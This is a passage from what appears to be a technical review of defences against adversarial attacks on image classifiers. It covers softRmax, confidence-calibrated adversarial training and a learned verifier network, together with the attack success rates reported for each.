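With a weight of 5, attacked pictures were more stable than genuine ones, so the detector tended to rate them as more genuine, but few attacks changed the label. Kalita and Singh conclude that their attacker can rarely fool the classifier and also keep the picture stable. The middle setting is more worrying because, at 8/255, 86% of attacks still succeeded while detection fell to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tried only three weights and one form of attack, and they do not claim robustness.

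The consistency check was tested only on pixel attacks. It would probably catch fewer pictures from the Latent Transfer Attack, which are optimised to survive resizing and cropping.

### Training for lower confidence away from the data

Another approach is to change the classifier so that it gives low confidence to unfamiliar inputs, a goal that it shares with the uncertainty maps and ensembles used on meaningless images. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, replace softmax with a function they call softRmax. Each class i gets a fixed target point eᵢ, a list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The probability of the class is

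(1 / ‖z − eᵢ‖²) ÷ (the sum of 1 / ‖z − eₖ‖² over all classes k)

where z is the network's list of raw outputs. (In this formula only, z is not a latent code.)

With two classes, outputs of (0.9, 0.1) lie close to the first target point and give a confidence of 98.8%. Outputs of (10, 0) are far from both points, at squared distances of 81 and 101, so the confidence is only 55%. Softmax would give the same outputs a confidence of 99.995%. An attacker can therefore no longer raise the confidence just by pushing one output higher.

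The new network resisted pixel attacks better than the softmax network, with almost the same accuracy on clean pictures. After ten gradient steps with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 33.9% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.02% for the softmax network, and 18.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.8%. After a one-step attack on the digits, its mistakes also had lower confidence than the softmax network's.

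Wang and Loog then tried a crude attack that uses no gradients. It moves each picture a fixed amount in the direction from the average picture of its own class to the average picture of the target class. For eight of the ten digits, this lowered the new network's accuracy further than the gradient attack did. For 3s, accuracy was 37.8% after the crude attack and 51.7% after the gradient attack.

They take this as proof that low confidence far from the data protects the network, because the gradient attack uselessly pushes pictures out there. The result also means the gradient attack was not the worst case. The targeted attack they describe takes a single step, but an attacker who knew the defence could take many small steps towards the target point of the wrong class. A latent-space attack would be easier still, since generated pictures tend to lie near the training data, where softRmax is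 meant to be confident.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tested their defence much harder. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label with full confidence everywhere within the pixel budget. Attacks often succeed just outside it. Stutz and colleagues instead teach the network to lose confidence as the change grows. They mix the correct label with an even split over all the classes, and the correct label's share is

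(1 − size of the change / ε)^ρ

until the change reaches ε, after which it is zero. With ρ at 10 and ten classes, the network should give the correct class 100% on an unaltered picture, 41% when the change is a tenth of the budget and about 10%, no more than any other class, when it is half.

The system rejects every picture whose confidence is below a threshold, which is set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean pictures. Stutz and colleagues ran attacks that tried to maximise the confidence of a wrong class, which is the right aim for an attacker who knows about the threshold. For each way of measuring the size of a change, they used seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each picture.

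A network trained only on changes within a max-norm limit was reportedly more robust than one given ordinary adversarial training, both to larger changes and to changes measured in other ways, and more accurate on clean pictures. The network's low confidence probably extends beyond the limit because nothing in training teaches it to be confident there.

The method also deals with latent-space changes large enough that they may produce a genuine example of another class. In that case, ordinary adversarial training would require full confidence in two contradictory labels. Stutz and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two points from different classes, their method can classify both correctly while ordinary adversarial training must get one wrong.

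The tests covered pixel changes, altered borders, noise-like images and common kinds of corruption, but not realistic images from a generator. Blending the pixels of a 2 and a 7 gave low confidence except close to either digit. A misclassified image that looks like a clean digit may well lie in the high-confidence region.

### A second network that checks the first

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a verifier. During training, they generate pictures that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier to classify, and the verifier learns to recover the original label from these pictures. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the label the classifier chose. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of ordinary pictures.

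The attacker in the tests knows both networks and tries to fool both. The table shows what share of 1,000 attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, averaged over three training runs.

| Images | Projected gradient descent, max norm 8/255 | Carlini and Wagner's attack, straight-line length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| House numbers | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

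Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked detectors based on the classifier's own confidence, directly targeting each detector's score. The verifier did substantially better than those detectors under the max-norm attacks, even though more than half of the attacks got past it. A plain confidence threshold is therefore a very weak defence against an attacker who knows about it.

The verifier trained only on max-norm attacks, which may be why it did badly against the other kind on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The size of the change matters too. A change of length 3, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by about 14/255 in a 32 × 32 picture but only about 5/255 in a 96 × 96 one, the standard size for STL-10. The Latent Transfer Attack typically changed pixel values by 20/255 to 29/255, so the verifier's results on the smaller pictures are probably the better guide to how well it would work against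 a latent-space attack.
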